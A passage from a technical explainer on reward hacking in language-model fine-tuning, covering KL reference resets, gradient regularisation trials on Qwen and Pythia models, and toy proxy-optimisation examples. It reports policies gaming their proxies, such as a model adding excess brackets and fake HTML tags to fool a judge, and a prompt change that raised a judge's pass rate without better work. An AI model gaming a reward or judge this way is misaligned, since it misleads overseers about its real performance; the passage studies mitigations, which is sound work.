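Worst-case training improved the worst case in every task but lowered true reward in three of them. Its worst-case scores were all below zero, the score a policy gets by staying at the reference. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, training started from the reference policy, so the search ended lower on its own objective than it began, perhaps because the estimates of χ² were still inaccurate.

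A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did better in both tasks where the researchers tried it, with true rewards of 16.46 in the traffic task and 3.65 in the pandemic task.

Training the second network more thoroughly increased the running time from about 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 hours to 37 in insulin dosing. The designer must also choose r. On the original traffic scale, the true reward was −750 with r = 0.3 but −1,034 with r = 0.5, slightly below the reference policy's −1,004.

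### Resetting the reference policy

A cleaner test of the path keeps the KL penalty but replaces its reference with the current policy at regular intervals. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds with penalty strength β give a policy proportional to

π_ref(y)·e^(k·r(y)/β),

where r(y) is now the proxy reward of output y. A single run with strength β/k and no resets has the same optimum, so any difference between the two must come from how the search gets there.

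Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues made this comparison for summarising Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A separate "gold" reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the results. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other kept β fixed at 0.06. By step 1,200 their proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β in stages to match the resets also helped, but less.

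With resets, the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.0%. These results are good evidence that the training path can matter, although the comparison assumes an optimum that real training rounds may not reach.

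Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter maxima. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient shrank after the proxy reward had levelled off in each round. The reward model's error on the policy's current outputs also fell, as did the amount of proxy reward lost to small random changes in the parameters. All three could simply be falling with training time, so the run does not show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

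### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularisation seeks flat maxima directly. If J is the expected proxy reward, it maximises

J − (γ/2)‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term requires knowing how the gradient changes along its own direction. Ackermann and colleagues estimate this by taking a tiny step along the gradient, measuring the gradient again and dividing the difference by the step size.

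With a single parameter, the search moves in the direction J′(1 − γJ″), where J′ is the slope of the proxy reward and J″ is its curvature. Every stationary point of J remains stationary, so the penalty does not remove any bad maximum. It slows the search where the slope is getting steeper and reverses it where J″ exceeds 1/γ. The foot of a narrow spike has high curvature, so a search can climb a broad hill but fail to enter the spike. If the search starts near the top of the spike, where the curvature is negative, the penalty does not push it off.

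### From flatness to accuracy

The argument that flat maxima are accurate has three steps. First, regularisation favours maxima where small changes in the parameters reduce the proxy reward only slightly. Second, flatness in the parameters implies that similar outputs seldom get very different proxy scores. The proof of this second step assumes that outputs are continuous, with fixed Gaussian noise around a mean that the parameters can move in every direction, and that the proxy's slope changes gradually.

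The third step assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that two outputs a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ for some constant L. If the proxy scores of such a pair differ by more than K, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. If a share P of the policy's pairs has this defect, the reward model's preference loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

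2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

For K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

This proves that sharp scores imply errors, but not that flat scores are accurate. Flatness gives an upper limit on P, and P gives a lower limit on the excess loss, so together they give no upper limit on the loss. A proxy that adds the same undeserved bonus to every long answer can be both flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima and cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this.

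The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for some tasks. Changing one digit in a mathematical answer can make it wrong, while rewriting the whole explanation may leave it correct. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of wording, but the proof does not cover discrete text, which is what language models produce.

### Flat maxima and plateaus

The gradient is small both at a flat maximum and on a plateau, but only on the plateau does some direction still lead upwards.

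The penalty can trap a search near a plateau. Suppose a policy chooses between a good output with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. A single parameter x gives the good output a probability of σ(x). Ordinary gradient ascent always moves towards the good output, but the slope steepens as the search leaves the plateau at low x, which increases the penalty. With γ = 20, the penalty creates a new local maximum where the good output has a probability of about 6%. A search from any starting probability below about 39% ends there, even though the reward contains no error.

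The language-model runs used γ between 0.001 and 0.1, but that does not rule out this problem, because the effect of γ depends on the scale of the parameters. Low reward variance also makes the policy gradient small, so the penalty favours policies whose outputs all get nearly the same score. These include the nearly deterministic policies that, in policy gradient theory, stall on a mediocre output. A gradient penalty is therefore more promising when the main danger is a sharp error in the proxy than when training is slow.

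### Trials of gradient regularisation

The next table compares methods on Qwen 2.5 models. In the instruction-following trials, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences used to fit the reward model and judged the results, so its errors cannot be detected from these trials. The mathematics trials used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and checked final answers against the correct ones.

| Proxy used in training | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
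|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, instructions | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, instructions | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
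| Fixed rules, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The first three rows give the share of answers that the judge preferred to reference answers, and the others give accuracy. The results with a language-model judge as the proxy are the most convincing, because accuracy can be checked independently against the correct answers. Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The researchers saw the smaller model add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

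The fixed rules gave up to 3 points for format and 2 for a correct answer. This resembles the earlier half-credit experiments, in which easy partial rewards could stall learning. The gradient penalty gave slightly worse formatting but better accuracy than the KL penalty, so it did not cause the kind of stall shown in the two-output example. But Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty on the mathematics tasks, and a better KL setting might narrow the gap.

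The whole instruction-following procedure was repeated three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% compared with 40.2%.

The gradient penalty added little computation. In one mathematics set-up, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the penalty lengthened the parameter update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. In the three instruction-following repeats, the gradient-penalty runs reached their stopping points sooner than the KL runs.

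It is less clear that the method works for the reason the theory gives. The formula requires fresh outputs for the second gradient, but the main experiments reused the old ones. In a test with one run per setting, using fresh outputs gave worse results at three of four penalty strengths. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the fresh outputs made the gradient estimate noisier.

### Weights, selection and prompts

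A designer can also optimise a proxy without changing a model's parameters, by selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares parameter changes, output selection and prompt rewriting in an exact calculation with five possible outputs. It assigns the true rewards and runs no language models.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
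|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The stand-in for weight training can assign any probabilities to the outputs, subject to a KL penalty that becomes weaker. Selection draws up to 4,096 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along one fixed pattern, up to a limit.

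| Method | Highest true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The starting true reward is 0.31. The narrow range of prompts protects the policy from the rare bad outputs under proxy A, but not from the common bad output under proxy B, because even a small change can make that output more frequent.

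The paper distinguishes how far a class of policies could exploit a proxy from how far a particular search does. If one class contains another, the largest possible gap between proxy and true reward is at least as great in the larger class, but a search through the larger class may still end with a smaller gap. The stand-in for weight training can represent every policy that selection produces, and its largest possible gap is 0.9 under either proxy. Under proxy A, however, its search ended with a gap of only about 0.53, while selection came close to 0.9.

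Distance from the starting policy does not determine the gap between the proxy and the true objective either. In another example from the paper, three outputs are equally likely and equally good, but the proxy overrates the second by 1 point. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% is much further from the start by KL than one with 33%, 40% and 27%, but its gap is smaller (0.15 compared with 0.40) because it chooses the overrated output less often.

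The effect of the χ² penalty in the five-output problem depends on the proxy. Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward under the starting policy. Setting λ based on this correlation gives a policy with a true reward of about 0.75, higher than any of the three methods reached. Proxy B's correlation is −0.43, so the bound does not apply, and even small steps towards a higher proxy reward lower the true reward.

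The paper cites a production case in which a prompt change raised a score without improving the work. The revised prompt used a judge's preferred vocabulary, and the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.
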